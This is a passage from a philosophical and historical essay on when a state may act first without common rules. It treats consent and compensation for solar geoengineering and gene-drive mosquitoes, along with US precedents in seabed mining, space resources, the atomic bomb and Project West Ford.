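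The answer could also depend on the technology and on what the people affected believe about authority. Wong cites the philosopher Kyle Whyte, who wants researchers to begin early and design any consent process with Indigenous peoples, following those peoples' own laws. In an abstract reprinted in Turtle Talk's *Kyle Whyte on Indigenous Peoples and Solar Radiation Management*, Whyte warns that sudden changes to the land could force communities to move. Hands Off Mother Earth goes further in its campaign manifesto (2025), claiming that geoengineering itself violates Indigenous jurisprudence.

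In February 2023, two balloons from Reno, Nevada, released a little sulphur dioxide on their way to Northern California. Beaumont (2024), in *How Solar Geoengineering is Clouding Issues of Tribal Consent*, treats the release as a question of tribal authority. The amount was too small to change anyone's rainfall, but a people with authority over a territory can object without proving injury, just as a householder can ask a trespasser to leave without proving damage.

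### A veto for everyone

Suppose a first mover had to get explicit consent only from governments. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations were 99 per cent likely to accept a good proposal, and they decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 14 per cent of the time. Some might refuse for bad reasons, such as wanting to be paid for agreeing. A veto could protect the farmer from drought, but it would also let a distant government keep him in a heatwave he badly wanted to escape.

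The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* describes a scenario in which five developing countries threaten to start a geoengineering spraying programme unless rich countries keep their climate promises, including $100 billion a year in aid. Any country may help plan the programme, but rich countries must first pay their share of the aid. Spraying starts only if most participants approve. The Oxford Principles would forbid this without the consent of every affected community. The essay calls that requirement a sleight of hand because it strictly limits what poor countries deliberately do to protect themselves but not the emissions that endanger them, which their people were never asked to consent to.

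This is a good argument against letting rich polluters block relief, but other poor countries may also object to the cooling. The essay says the tropics would generally gain most from it, and cites a study that found a way of spraying that would bring every region closer to its preindustrial temperature and rainfall. The same study found that a plan designed to maximise the global benefit might harm the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Herders there could refuse that plan without defending anyone's privileges.

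People affected by a decision can have a say in it without having a veto. *Climate Change, Climate Engineering, and the 'Global Poor'*, by the political philosopher Marion Hourdequin, starts from the principle that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a part in making it, directly or indirectly. She adds that the other participants must take them seriously as equals, which a formal invitation doesn't guarantee.

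Hourdequin is responding to Joshua Horton and David Keith, who argue that there is an obligation to research spraying for the sake of developing countries. They say that warming hurts the poor most, that cutting emissions works too slowly to spare them, and that adapting to the heat costs more than spraying. Hourdequin worries that this is paternalism, which means acting in someone's supposed interest without their consent. Some of the people Horton and Keith hope to help may care about who controls the climate as well as how hot it gets, which a researcher would not learn by counting only deaths from heat.

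### Do polluters lose the right to refuse?

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that consent is not absolute, and that others may override a refusal by primary contributors to the emissions behind the crisis. Their position is attractive. By analogy, if a factory has poisoned a river, its owner can't forbid the villagers downstream to build a treatment plant just because it would spoil his view.

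Many refusals don't meet that condition. According to Mulugetta et al. (2023), African governments, with support from other developing countries, helped defeat a UN Environment Assembly resolution calling for more research into the benefits and risks of spraying. Most of those countries have emitted very little, so Pacaol and Tumulak's argument doesn't justify overriding them.

The condition also doesn't specify who may override a refusal. The United States and China are both very large emitters, so each could apparently ignore the other's refusal and spray. A state may lose its standing to complain by polluting, but that doesn't give a rival polluter any authority.

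Overriding those states' refusal also affects people who have contributed almost nothing to climate change, such as a child in Ohio, who will breathe whatever comes down. Even a factory owner, who has contributed more, keeps his right not to be poisoned. So the override is most plausible when the person refusing would lose a convenience or a profit, and least plausible when she would lose her health or her food. Somebody also has to decide who counts as a primary contributor, and a first mover that wanted to ignore India would presumably go by total emissions, not emissions per person.

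### When is it enough to pay?

Perhaps the first mover could go ahead without the farmer's consent and compensate him. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick pictures a line around each person that marks what others may not do to her. He asks whether others may cross the line without her consent if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave her no worse off than if they hadn't crossed it.

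One of Nozick's objections to letting people act first and pay later concerns the price. Suppose that imposing a certain risk is worth $200 to Oceania and the farmer would accept it for $30. If they bargained, they would settle on a price in between, which Nozick calls "market compensation". If Oceania can act first and pay later, it pays only $30 and keeps all the gains from a deal the farmer never made. Nozick thinks the best way to discover the market price is to have the two sides negotiate.

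Another reason is fear. A man who broke his arm in a fall might be satisfied with $2,000 in compensation. But if a stranger says that he may break the man's arm next month and will pay $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month afraid. Even if attackers had to compensate their victims for this fear, people who were afraid but never attacked would get nothing. Nozick thinks this justifies prohibiting such acts. By contrast, someone who hears that her car may be taken next month, with full compensation for the inconvenience, won't spend the month afraid. Nozick adds that some injuries can't be compensated at all, and that the person who causes one may not have the money.

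Nozick also sees a problem with forbidding every crossing that the victim hasn't agreed to. Careful people would live in fear of being punished for accidents. Sometimes identifying the victim in advance is impossible or enormously expensive, and the act may do a lot of good. Nozick argues that one should look among these cases for acts that people may do without prior consent if they pay compensation afterwards. He excludes acts that cause general fear.

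Nozick's tests are useful here, though he wasn't writing about the climate. Nobody can say in advance which farmers will lose a harvest, so the kind of consent he describes is hard to get. The test of fear depends more on the farmer's circumstances. A bad year may be like losing the car for a while if he has savings and insurance, but it is more like the threat to his arm if his children go hungry when the rain fails, and not knowing the odds probably makes the fear worse. A programme that endangered many people's food would therefore fail the test even with a generous promise of compensation, while a much milder one might pass.

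Forbidding a risky act can also create a duty to compensate. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains how Nozick applies this to private firms that protect people's rights in the state of nature. The dominant firm may stop outsiders from enforcing justice for themselves, because doing so puts everyone at risk, but it has to compensate them. By the same reasoning, if other countries forbid Oceania to spray because spraying is too dangerous for them, they owe Oceania some help with its sea walls.

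### A drought after the flights begin

Suppose spraying raises the yearly risk of drought in the farmer's region from 10 to 13 per cent, and a drought costs him $1,000. A few years into the programme, a drought comes. It may be one of the three extra droughts the region can now expect in a century, or one of the ten it could have expected anyway. Oceania could compensate him in several ways.

| What Oceania pays each farmer | In a drought year | In any other year | Average per year |
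|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $1,000 | $0 | $130 |
| The share of the risk it added (3/13) | $231 | $0 | $30 |
| A sum in advance to everyone exposed | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Damages only if it probably caused the drought | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If Oceania pays the whole loss, the farmer is fully covered, but Oceania is also paying for droughts it did not cause. It pays an average of $130 a year, though it has added only $30 a year to his expected losses, so it has become his insurer.

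If Oceania pays 3/13 of each loss, the average payment is exactly right, but every individual payment is wrong. A farmer who lost $1,000 in this drought receives $231, which is $769 too little if the spraying caused the drought and $231 more than Oceania owed him if it didn't.

Paying in advance recognises that Oceania is imposing a risk on him even in years when the rain comes, and it gives him the money while he can still use it to prepare. If he could buy insurance at a perfectly fair price, $30 would buy $231 of cover, the same as the second scheme. Real insurers charge more and may not want to cover a region where every farm fails in the same year. If he spends the money on school fees instead, he has none of it left when the drought arrives.

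The last row shows the result under a common legal standard, by which courts award damages only if the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. On these figures, the chance that spraying caused a given drought is 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent, so the farmer loses his case after every drought, although Oceania is responsible for about three of them in a century. If spraying had raised the risk to 21 per cent, he would win every case and recover the whole loss.

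Even the figure of 3 in 13 assumes that spraying adds droughts without preventing any, but it might well change which years have droughts. In the extreme case, a year's rainfall with spraying would be unrelated to what it would have been without it, so there would be a 90 per cent chance that this year's drought wouldn't have happened otherwise. Over a century, spraying would cause about 11.7 droughts and prevent about 8.7, which still leaves three extra. Oceania could truthfully say that it had saved nearly as many harvests as it had ruined, but that wouldn't help a farmer who has no crop this winter and can truthfully say that Oceania is probably the reason.

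It would also be very hard to check that the risk had risen at all. Even if everyone knew that the old risk was exactly 10 per cent, it would typically take almost 400 years of the region's weather records to distinguish a rise to 13 per cent from chance. The estimate has to come from climate models, and the farmer has to trust whoever runs them. Existing climate harms are similar, as the Breakthrough Institute notes, because linking a failed crop to warming takes complicated statistics, and often even the victims can't see the connection.

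What Oceania owes also depends on the baseline. If warming would have pushed the risk to 15 per cent without the spraying, Oceania might argue that it owes nothing. Nozick deliberately leaves open whether to compare a person's situation with what it was before the act or with what it would have been without it. He does suggest that compensation should cover only the losses a person would have suffered after taking reasonable precautions. If a hardier crop would have saved half the harvest, Oceania would owe only for the other half. But that is fair only if the farmer knew about the risk and could afford the seed.

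Fairness depends on how benefits and harms are distributed, not only on the average outcome. Svoboda's *Aerosol Geoengineering Deployment and Fairness* uses John Broome's theory, on which a fair distribution satisfies people's claims in proportion to their strength. Both need and desert can give someone a claim. Suppose Oceania's fund can't cover everyone's losses. Broome's theory would give more to a tenant who can't buy food than to a landowner with savings, if need makes the tenant's claim stronger.

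Svoboda also argues that people who are morally responsible for climate change have a weaker claim to goods that depend on the climate, such as food and water. If the rain fails mainly in regions that have done little to cause climate change, the people who lose these goods have especially strong claims to them. This suggests that high emitters should pay into the fund even if Oceania does the spraying.

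Svoboda calls a result "incompletely fair" if it satisfies claims only partly. All four ways of paying the farmer are incompletely fair at best, but some are much worse than others. A small yearly payment to everyone exposed, with full payment after a drought for people who can't absorb the loss, seems better than making each victim prove what caused his drought. Oceania would sometimes pay too much, but it chose to take the risk and the farmer didn't, so it is fairer for Oceania to bear the cost of not knowing what caused a drought. Svoboda cautions that comparing policies this way doesn't show that any of them is permissible.

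### Consultation without a veto

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, puts prevention first, partly because compensation often can't restore what people had before. Its articles on transboundary harm apply to activities that international law doesn't prohibit but that risk causing significant physical harm in other countries. Spraying seems to be such an activity, and flights above the high seas could count too, because the articles cover any activity within a state's jurisdiction.

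The articles spell out the duties to assess the risk, give notice and consult. The notice must include the state's technical information, including both raw data and analysis, and the countries at risk have up to six months to reply. Any of the states concerned can then ask for consultations on how to prevent the harm or reduce the risk. The International Law Commission explains what good faith requires by quoting a court ruling that talks aren't meaningful if one side insists on its own position and won't consider changing it.

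The articles list factors for the states to weigh, including how important the activity is, whether the damage could be repaired, whether the activity could be done in another way or place, and who will pay for prevention. They also include the standards the objecting country applies to similar activities of its own, which would count against a government that objected to foreign sulphur while its power stations released large amounts.

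Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), a state may go ahead with a project if it can't reach agreement with the states that might be affected. Otherwise, the Commission says, those states would have a veto, and one acting in bad faith could block a project by dragging out talks. The state going ahead must still take the others' interests into account, and they keep all their legal rights. If the dispute remains unresolved, they can also ask for an impartial fact-finding commission.

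These articles aren't a treaty. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). The International Law Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

The articles avoid the trouble with unanimous consent, but if talks fail, they let the first mover decide for itself whether it has taken enough account of the farmer's interests. The farmer has no direct part in the process. His government speaks for him, and it may care more about a trade deal with Oceania than about his rainfall.

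So Oceania should do more than the articles require. It should give notice early enough for farmers to change what they plant. Before it fixes the dose and the release sites, it should hear objections, including those from peoples whose governments don't represent them, and publicly explain why it rejects any. An assessor it can't dismiss should estimate the risk, since the difference between 10 and 13 per cent determines how much it owes. Monitoring of rain, harvests and health has to begin well before the first flight, or there will be no baseline for the later results. Oceania should also put the compensation money beyond its own reach, in case it goes bankrupt or changes its mind.

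Someone other than Oceania must also be able to stop the programme. Oceania's promise to stop if things go badly offers little protection if Oceania decides what counts as badly. Oceania and other countries should agree beforehand on what would trigger a halt and who would declare it. After decades of spraying, a halt would have to reduce the dose slowly to avoid termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow a sudden stop.

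### Asking a village about its mosquitoes

Gene drives raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Researchers hope to use them to fight malaria, which killed 610,000 people in 2024, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* describes one design in which female mosquitoes that carry the genetic change can't produce eggs. In laboratory cages, the population collapses as the change spreads. Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild.

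A household can choose whether to use a bed net, but it can't opt out of changes to the village's mosquitoes. If every resident had to consent, one person could keep the whole village exposed to malaria, so researchers consult communities instead. Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, is talking to communities and policymakers in Ghana, although any use of the technology there is some way off. In NewsGhana's *Inside the science*, Martin Lukindu, one of the consortium's researchers in Uganda, says people must understand how scientists test a new technology before anyone considers using it.

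Target Malaria began working in Burkina Faso in 2012 and released genetically modified mosquitoes there in 2019, the first such release in Africa. The mosquitoes were sterile males without a gene drive. In August 2025 the government ordered the project to stop, sealed its facilities and announced that it would destroy the remaining samples. Pulselive Kenya's *Why Burkina Faso has shut down Bill Gates-backed anti-malaria project* reports that a coalition of local groups had called the technology unpredictable, and that critics objected to European laboratories using African countries as testing grounds. Target Malaria replied that it had obeyed the law and had permits from the national biosafety and environmental agencies.

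It is hard to say whether the community withdrew its consent, because it isn't obvious who speaks for it. The ministry that stopped the project belongs to a military government that took power in a coup and has also revoked the licences of several foreign organisations. The coalition wants safer ways to fight malaria. More than 16,000 people in Burkina Faso died of the disease in 2023, and some villagers may have hoped the project would succeed. An agreement with a whole community binds members who disagree, so it is only as good as the way the community makes decisions.

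The government was able to stop the project partly because the released mosquitoes would not have lasting effects. The ministry said they carried no traits that could pass to later generations, according to Al Jazeera's *بوركينا فاسو توقف مشروعا جينيا مثيرا للجدل لمكافحة الملاريا*. If they had carried a working gene drive, sealing the laboratory would have been too late to stop it from spreading. A village that agrees to a trial with sterile males can change its mind the next year, but agreeing to a gene drive may be irreversible.

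If communities in Ghana one day agreed to a gene drive in mosquitoes, it could spread to neighbouring Burkina Faso, whose government has just refused one. The Ghanaians' consent wouldn't settle what they owed people across the border. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's public health agency, thinks African countries should assess the evidence independently, own the data and keep the final decision. UA.News reports that he also asked who would be liable for harm, who would monitor a release, and whether anyone could stop it. A single country can't settle all of this alone, because mosquitoes cross borders.

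### What a justified first mover still owes

Suppose Oceania was right to spray. It consulted everyone it could, nothing safer would have worked, and the programme saved far more people than it harmed. Oceania might think it owes the farmer nothing, because it did nothing wrong.

A hiker who breaks into a cabin during a blizzard does nothing wrong, but he should still pay for the door. Svoboda similarly holds that preventing someone's claim from being satisfied is always unfair, even when it is permissible all things considered. If he is right, the farmer still has a claim even if Oceania was justified, whether by an emergency or, as Smith argues, by rebellion against the states that dominate it.

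Oceania therefore still has to compensate him, and it can't count the people it saved in Mumbai as part of the payment. They could reasonably contribute, since they gained from a programme that made him lose his harvest. Oceania also has to tell him the truth about what it did and what its models now predict, even if the predictions make the programme look worse than before. The International Law Commission treats the duty to prevent harm as a continuing one, so Oceania must keep monitoring the results and adjust the programme when it learns of a safer way to run it. It also shares the duty to help build a body that can judge its decisions. Until that body exists, Oceania can't stop the flights suddenly just because paying for them has become inconvenient.

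If stopping the programme would kill thousands, the farmer can't insist that Oceania stop it for his sake, and he may have no grounds for wanting Oceania punished. But if someone in his family has died in the drought, no payment can leave that person as well off as before. Oceania can support the survivors and admit its part in the death, but they don't have to forgive Oceania.

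## What followed when states acted first and left the rules for later?

Oceania is imaginary, so nobody can check whether it would keep a promise to help build common rules, but we can check what happened when the United States went first with deep-sea mining, space mining, the atomic bomb and a belt of copper needles in orbit. In each case, we can ask what the American government said about future rules, whether those rules followed, whether they changed its position, and what other countries received.

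### Mining the deep seabed

Lumps of rock rich in manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper lie on the floor of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, outside any country's waters. In 1970, the United States voted for a UN resolution that called such minerals the common heritage of mankind, expecting a treaty to define that phrase. Ten years later, the treaty talks were still under way, and American companies were reluctant to invest without knowing what the rules would be.

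The U.S. Congress passed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980) without waiting for an international treaty. The Act lets a federal agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), license American companies to explore and mine the deep seabed. Its full title describes an interim procedure "pending adoption of an international regime", and its first listed purpose is to encourage a treaty. Congress claimed no sovereignty over the seabed and no ownership of its minerals. A licence excludes only other Americans and the citizens of countries that have compatible laws and recognise American licences. If anyone else interferes, the Secretary of State must try to resolve the dispute peacefully, for example through negotiation or a tribunal that both sides accept. Commercial mining could not begin before 1988.

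The law did nearly everything a Kantian could ask of a first mover. Congress didn't try to bind outsiders, and it expected disputes with them to go before a judge. But it also wanted any treaty to let American companies that had already started continue, without new burdens heavy enough to put them out of business. This is similar to the shepherd agreeing to a court only if her fence stays roughly where it is.

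Congress also planned to share some of the proceeds with other countries. It set a tax of 3.75 per cent on an "imputed value", defined as 20 per cent of the metals' market value. A company that raised $1 billion worth of metal would have paid $7.5 million into a fund for those countries. The tax was to end after ten years at the latest, and if no treaty bound the United States by then, Congress could spend the fund as it liked. Nobody mined commercially in those years, so the tax raised no money.

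The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created an International Seabed Authority to grant mining rights, but President Ronald Reagan refused to sign it. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) describes the American objections and how a 1994 revision answered them. The United States had complained that an assembly with one vote per country would make policy, that it had no guaranteed seat on the council, that the treaty limited production, and that mining companies would have to hand over their technology. The revision reserved a council seat for the country with the largest economy, which was the United States. It let any three members of a four-member group of industrial states block most council decisions, and it dropped the production limits and the requirement to hand over technology. It also gave American licence holders terms "similar to and no less favourable than"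 those of other early investors. Russia abstained in the vote, complaining that this favoured the United States.

President Bill Clinton then asked the Senate to approve the treaty. In his message, printed in the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994), he said that the revision met the American objections. The Senate has never approved the treaty, so the United States still isn't a member.

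Other countries rewrote the common rules to suit the United States, but its decision to go first with the 1980 law was probably only part of the reason. The State Department told Clinton that the end of the Cold War and a growing reliance on free markets had made the revision possible, and all the other major industrial countries had also stayed out of the original treaty. American companies had only explored the seabed, so most of the United States' influence probably came from its refusal to join the treaty rather than from anything it had done there. The licences did give it particular claims to protect. In *U.S. can mine the deep seabed without ratifying UNCLOS*, Steven Groves, an American critic of the treaty, points out that Lockheed Martin's claims are older than the treaty and says that negotiators had to write them into it.

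Developing countries gave up much of what they had won in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. In return, almost every industrial country joined the treaty, except the United States, whose objections had done most to reshape it.

### An interim law after 46 years

In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered NOAA to speed up its reviews of seabed mining in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, then applied through an American subsidiary under the 1980 Act. It has two applications under way:

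- One is for exploration only, over about 122,000 square kilometres, a little less than the area of England. NOAA certified it in May 2026. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) describes this in its headline as approval of a licence, but NOAA still has to complete an environmental review before it decides whether to issue one.
- The other is for exploration and commercial mining over about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in the company's first request. NOAA expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify it, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026).

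Certification of the second application wouldn't allow mining to begin either. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that NOAA must then publish a draft environmental study, take comments and finish the study before it decides on the permit. Before the certification date slipped from October to December, TMC said it hoped for a decision by the end of March 2027. Other companies are following TMC, and Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. has cleared an early stage of the same process.

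The company has some reason to be impatient, because the International Seabed Authority has issued exploration contracts but still has no rules for commercial mining. Its 172 members ended their annual meeting this summer without agreeing on any, and more than 45 states now want a moratorium, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). However, the treaty provides a remedy for delay. Oxman explains that if a state asks for rules on behalf of a company that wants to mine, the council has two years to adopt them. If it fails, it must be willing to approve an application provisionally without them. The Pacific island state of Nauru made such a request in 2021 for one of The Metals Company's subsidiaries. The two years ran out in 2023, and states disagree about what the Authority now has to do. The company could have pressed its claim to provisional approval, though it might have lost.

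The Metals Company still relies on the treaty when the treaty helps it. Two of its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority, which is looking into whether they have complied with them. The subsidiaries brought a case against the Authority before the treaty's own tribunal, complaining of unfair treatment. In July 2026 the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to give them the information they needed to respond, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) explains. In the company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026), its chief executive says that "strong institutions, accountability, and the rule of law" are critical to the industry. The subsidiaries are entitled to a fair hearing whatever their parent company does elsewhere, but its praise for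 the tribunal is hard to reconcile with its request that a country outside the treaty let it mine without the Authority's approval.

In 1980, Congress was acting before shared rules existed. Now there is a common authority the United States could join, with a seat available to it and terms that a president said were good enough. The American government can still argue that a treaty binds only the states that accept it and that mining is a freedom of the high seas. Whatever its legal merits, that argument is different from saying that no authority exists. Kant allowed some states to delay what right requires, but not to postpone it forever. After 46 years, the interim law is beginning to look like the kind of delay he ruled out.

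Affected parties of any citizenship can at least sue under the Act if a violation may harm a valid legal interest of theirs. Conservation groups did so in September 2026, claiming that NOAA had certified the exploration application without showing the public the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). But these suits must go to an American court, under American law, so the country that acted first also decides the dispute.

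### Owning what one digs up in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves all states free to explore and use space, but it rules out national appropriation of the Moon and other celestial bodies by claims of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Its drafters didn't settle whether a company may own ore that it digs up there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its parties to set up a mining regime once mining was about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, none of them a leading space power.

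In 2015, Congress passed the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which lets Americans own and sell resources they recover in space, as long as this is consistent with the country's international obligations. Congress also disclaimed sovereignty over any celestial body, in almost the same words it had used in the 1980 seabed law. Unlike the seabed law, the space law isn't interim and has no fund for other countries. In 2020, Trump issued an order stating that the United States didn't view space as a global commons and rejecting the Moon Agreement.

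Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. In 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for exploring space. More than fifty countries have now signed, though not China or Russia. The signatories affirm that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. They also promise, five years after the US law, to use their experience to help develop international rules, including at the United Nations. A UN working group is due to propose principles by 2027, but they would only be recommendations.

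The United States moved first, and so far its reading of the treaty has spread with little change. Supporters can fairly say that dozens of governments have considered that reading and found it reasonable, and that states often settle a treaty's meaning by how they act. But some of those governments may have signed mainly to join the American Moon programme, and countries that stayed out had no say in the text.

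Lawyers disagree about whether a state may allow this kind of mining. The International Institute of Space Law, an association of specialists, concluded in a December 2015 position paper that the American law was a possible reading of the treaty, because the treaty doesn't clearly prohibit taking resources. People who hold this view often compare space to the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns the fish it catches. The United States has kept the 382 kilograms of rock its astronauts brought back from the Moon, and no state has seriously disputed its right to it. But a right to keep what one mines doesn't settle how many companies may mine or who gets the best site. Ice on the Moon is probably concentrated in craters near the poles, and two companies may want the same crater. The institute therefore saw the American law as a possible starting point for international rules,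 not a substitute for them.

Others think the law breaches the ban on appropriation. When the law passed, Gbenga Oduntan, an international lawyer, called it an attack on settled principles of space law. The strongest argument for this view is that a company can own ore only under some legal system. If an American court protects the company's ore because Congress made it the owner, the United States is deciding who owns pieces of the Moon, which looks like a form of appropriation. The rocks astronauts brought back don't settle the question, because the treaty protects scientific research separately.

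The first argument seems better for small quantities, but the second becomes more persuasive as a company takes more of what is there. The freedom to use a crater is worth little to latecomers once its ice has gone, and unlike fish stocks, the ice won't replenish on any timescale that matters to them. Nobody has yet mined the Moon commercially, so states still have time to agree on rules before anyone uses up the best sites.

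### The atomic bomb

On 11 June 1945, seven scientists working on the atomic bomb in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, completed a report for the American government. They expected the United States to lose its monopoly within a few years and thought that only an international agreement could then prevent an arms race. Such an agreement would require trust, and other countries would struggle to believe that a government wanted to control these weapons if it had just built one in secret and dropped it without warning. The scientists wrote that using the bomb first would "prejudice the possibility of reaching an international agreement on the future control" of such weapons.

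The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still didn't surrender, the United States might consider using it with the United Nations' approval. If international control was hopeless, the report argued, early use would be even more doubtful, since it would start the arms race sooner.

Four senior scientists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported a few days later that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. But they recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. In July, President Harry Truman told Joseph Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Britain had agreed to the bomb's use, so the bombing was unilateral only towards countries outside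 this small coalition. The two bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

James Conant, the president of Harvard and another adviser, had predicted almost the opposite of what Franck did. He thought people would see the need to abolish war only if the bomb was used.

In June 1946, the United States proposed common rules to the United Nations. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country. No state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first, and to keep its veto.

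Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk. The Soviet proposal would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what anyone else was doing. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union admit inspectors and give up its own research while the Americans still had bombs. In July, during the talks, the United States exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

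The scientists were right that control would be difficult, but this doesn't show that the bombing caused the plan to fail. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so the secrecy alone had given him a reason for distrust. He sped up the Soviet programme within weeks of Hiroshima, but a successful demonstration in a desert might have had the same effect. US-Soviet rivalry could have defeated the plan even if the war had ended without an atomic bomb. The outcome doesn't support Conant's prediction either. The shock of Hiroshima may have encouraged an ambitious proposal within a year, but it didn't bring an agreement.

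When wider rules came, they mostly confirmed the first movers' advantage. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. These states must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons in return for that promise and help with civil nuclear power.

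### Copper needles in orbit

In 1963, the United States released hundreds of millions of copper needles about 3,500 kilometres above the earth. Each was less than two centimetres long and thinner than a human hair. The project, West Ford, was meant to form a belt that would reflect American military radio signals, in case an enemy cut the undersea cables. An attempt in 1961 had failed because the needles didn't spread out.

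Astronomers had protested well before the launch because they feared that the needles would interfere with their observations and that denser belts would follow. The British radio astronomer Bernard Lovell was troubled less by this experiment than by the idea that a country could do such a thing without international agreement.

President John F. Kennedy's government went ahead, but in 1961 it promised to launch no more needles after the experiment until it had evaluated the results and developed safeguards for science. The engineers also chose an orbit in which the pressure of sunlight would bring most of the needles down within a few years.

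The belt reflected signals for a while and did little measurable harm to astronomy, though some clumps of needles are still in orbit. By then, communications satellites could do the job better, so the government had no reason to want a second belt and could easily keep the promise.

Under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, a state must consult others before it does anything in space that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with their activities there. The West Ford needles were one of the incidents behind this rule, along with an American nuclear explosion in space in 1962 that damaged several satellites. The rule gave states a right to consultation, but no veto and no judge to decide what counts as harmful interference. Astronomers may have gained even less, because the rule protects activities in the exploration and use of space, and lawyers still debate whether that includes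 observing space from the ground.

### What can four cases show?

| Case | What did the first mover say about common rules? | Did they come? | Did they change its position? | What did others get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed mining | Its law was interim, pending a treaty | A treaty in 1982, revised in 1994, but still no mining code | Hardly, since it never joined | A treaty with most other states, but no mining revenue yet |
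| Space resources | Nothing in 2015; a general promise in 2020 | Non-binding accords, and UN talks due to finish in 2027 | Not so far | The option of signing the accords or passing similar laws |
| Atomic bomb | It proposed international control in 1946 | Not then; a much weaker treaty in 1968 | Little, since it kept its weapons | A promise of disarmament and help with civil nuclear power |
| Project West Ford | No more needles without a review | A duty to consult, in 1967 | Slightly, after it had lost interest in the project | Consultation without a veto |

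Common rules can still follow when a state acts first, as they did for the seabed and, in a modest form, after West Ford. But the first mover may not join them, even if it promised to accept common rules. The United States stayed out of the seabed treaty even after other countries had revised it.

These four cases can't show whether going first usually helps. Three of them count as successes if the seabed, the bomb and West Ford are included. But if common rules eventually came in half of all such disputes, whoever moved first, at least three out of four would still end that way about 31 per cent of the time. The cases also aren't a random sample. People remember them because they caused a quarrel and left good records, and would be less likely to write about a first mover that nobody objected to. The cases aren't fully independent, since Congress reused the seabed disclaimer for space, and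 lawyers now argue over how the treaty that followed West Ford applies to mining.

The United States also moved first in all four cases. Other countries rewrote a treaty in the hope that it would join, but they might not do that for Oceania. In both mining cases, the first move was a law, and commercial mining hasn't yet followed. Those two cases show how other states respond to a claim, which may be very different from how they would respond to a failed monsoon.

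A better test would include cases in which states set rules before anyone acted. In 1991, the countries that govern Antarctica agreed to ban mining there before any company had started. That counts against the idea that states make rules only when someone's actions force them to. But no company was close to making money from Antarctic minerals, just as the American military no longer needed copper needles by the time it accepted a duty to consult. Perhaps states agree on common rules most easily when none of them has much to lose, whether or not someone has already acted. Both cases fit that explanation, but two cases are too few to test it.

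## What must a first mover do to bring common rules about?

Kant requires anyone with a provisional right to be ready to accept a judge. Oceania's president can say in every speech that she wants common rules for spraying, but the farmer's government can't observe whether she is ready to accept one. It can only look at what she has set up, signed and given away.

Kant offers no checklist, so the tests below are an inference from his view.

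| What to ask | What would pass | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Can the deployment end? | An end date that applies unless someone other than the first mover extends it | A promise to review progress |
| Does the first mover accept an outside judge? | A body it can't dismiss and would pay a price for ignoring | An advisory board it appoints |
| Does it share control and information? | Other states hold the raw data and could run the programme themselves | Published summaries |
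| Does it avoid gains that make later rules harder to agree? | No profit or bargaining power that a shared regime would have to take away | Income that grows with the programme |

The judge also needs some claim to act for the people affected. In *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, Stilz (2024) proposes four conditions that together would make an international climate authority legitimate. The authority must be necessary for cooperation that morality requires, its laws must be minimally just, it must leave peoples room to run their own affairs, and a qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples must authorise it. If that majority were two-thirds of the 193 UN members, 64 governments could refuse without blocking the rest.

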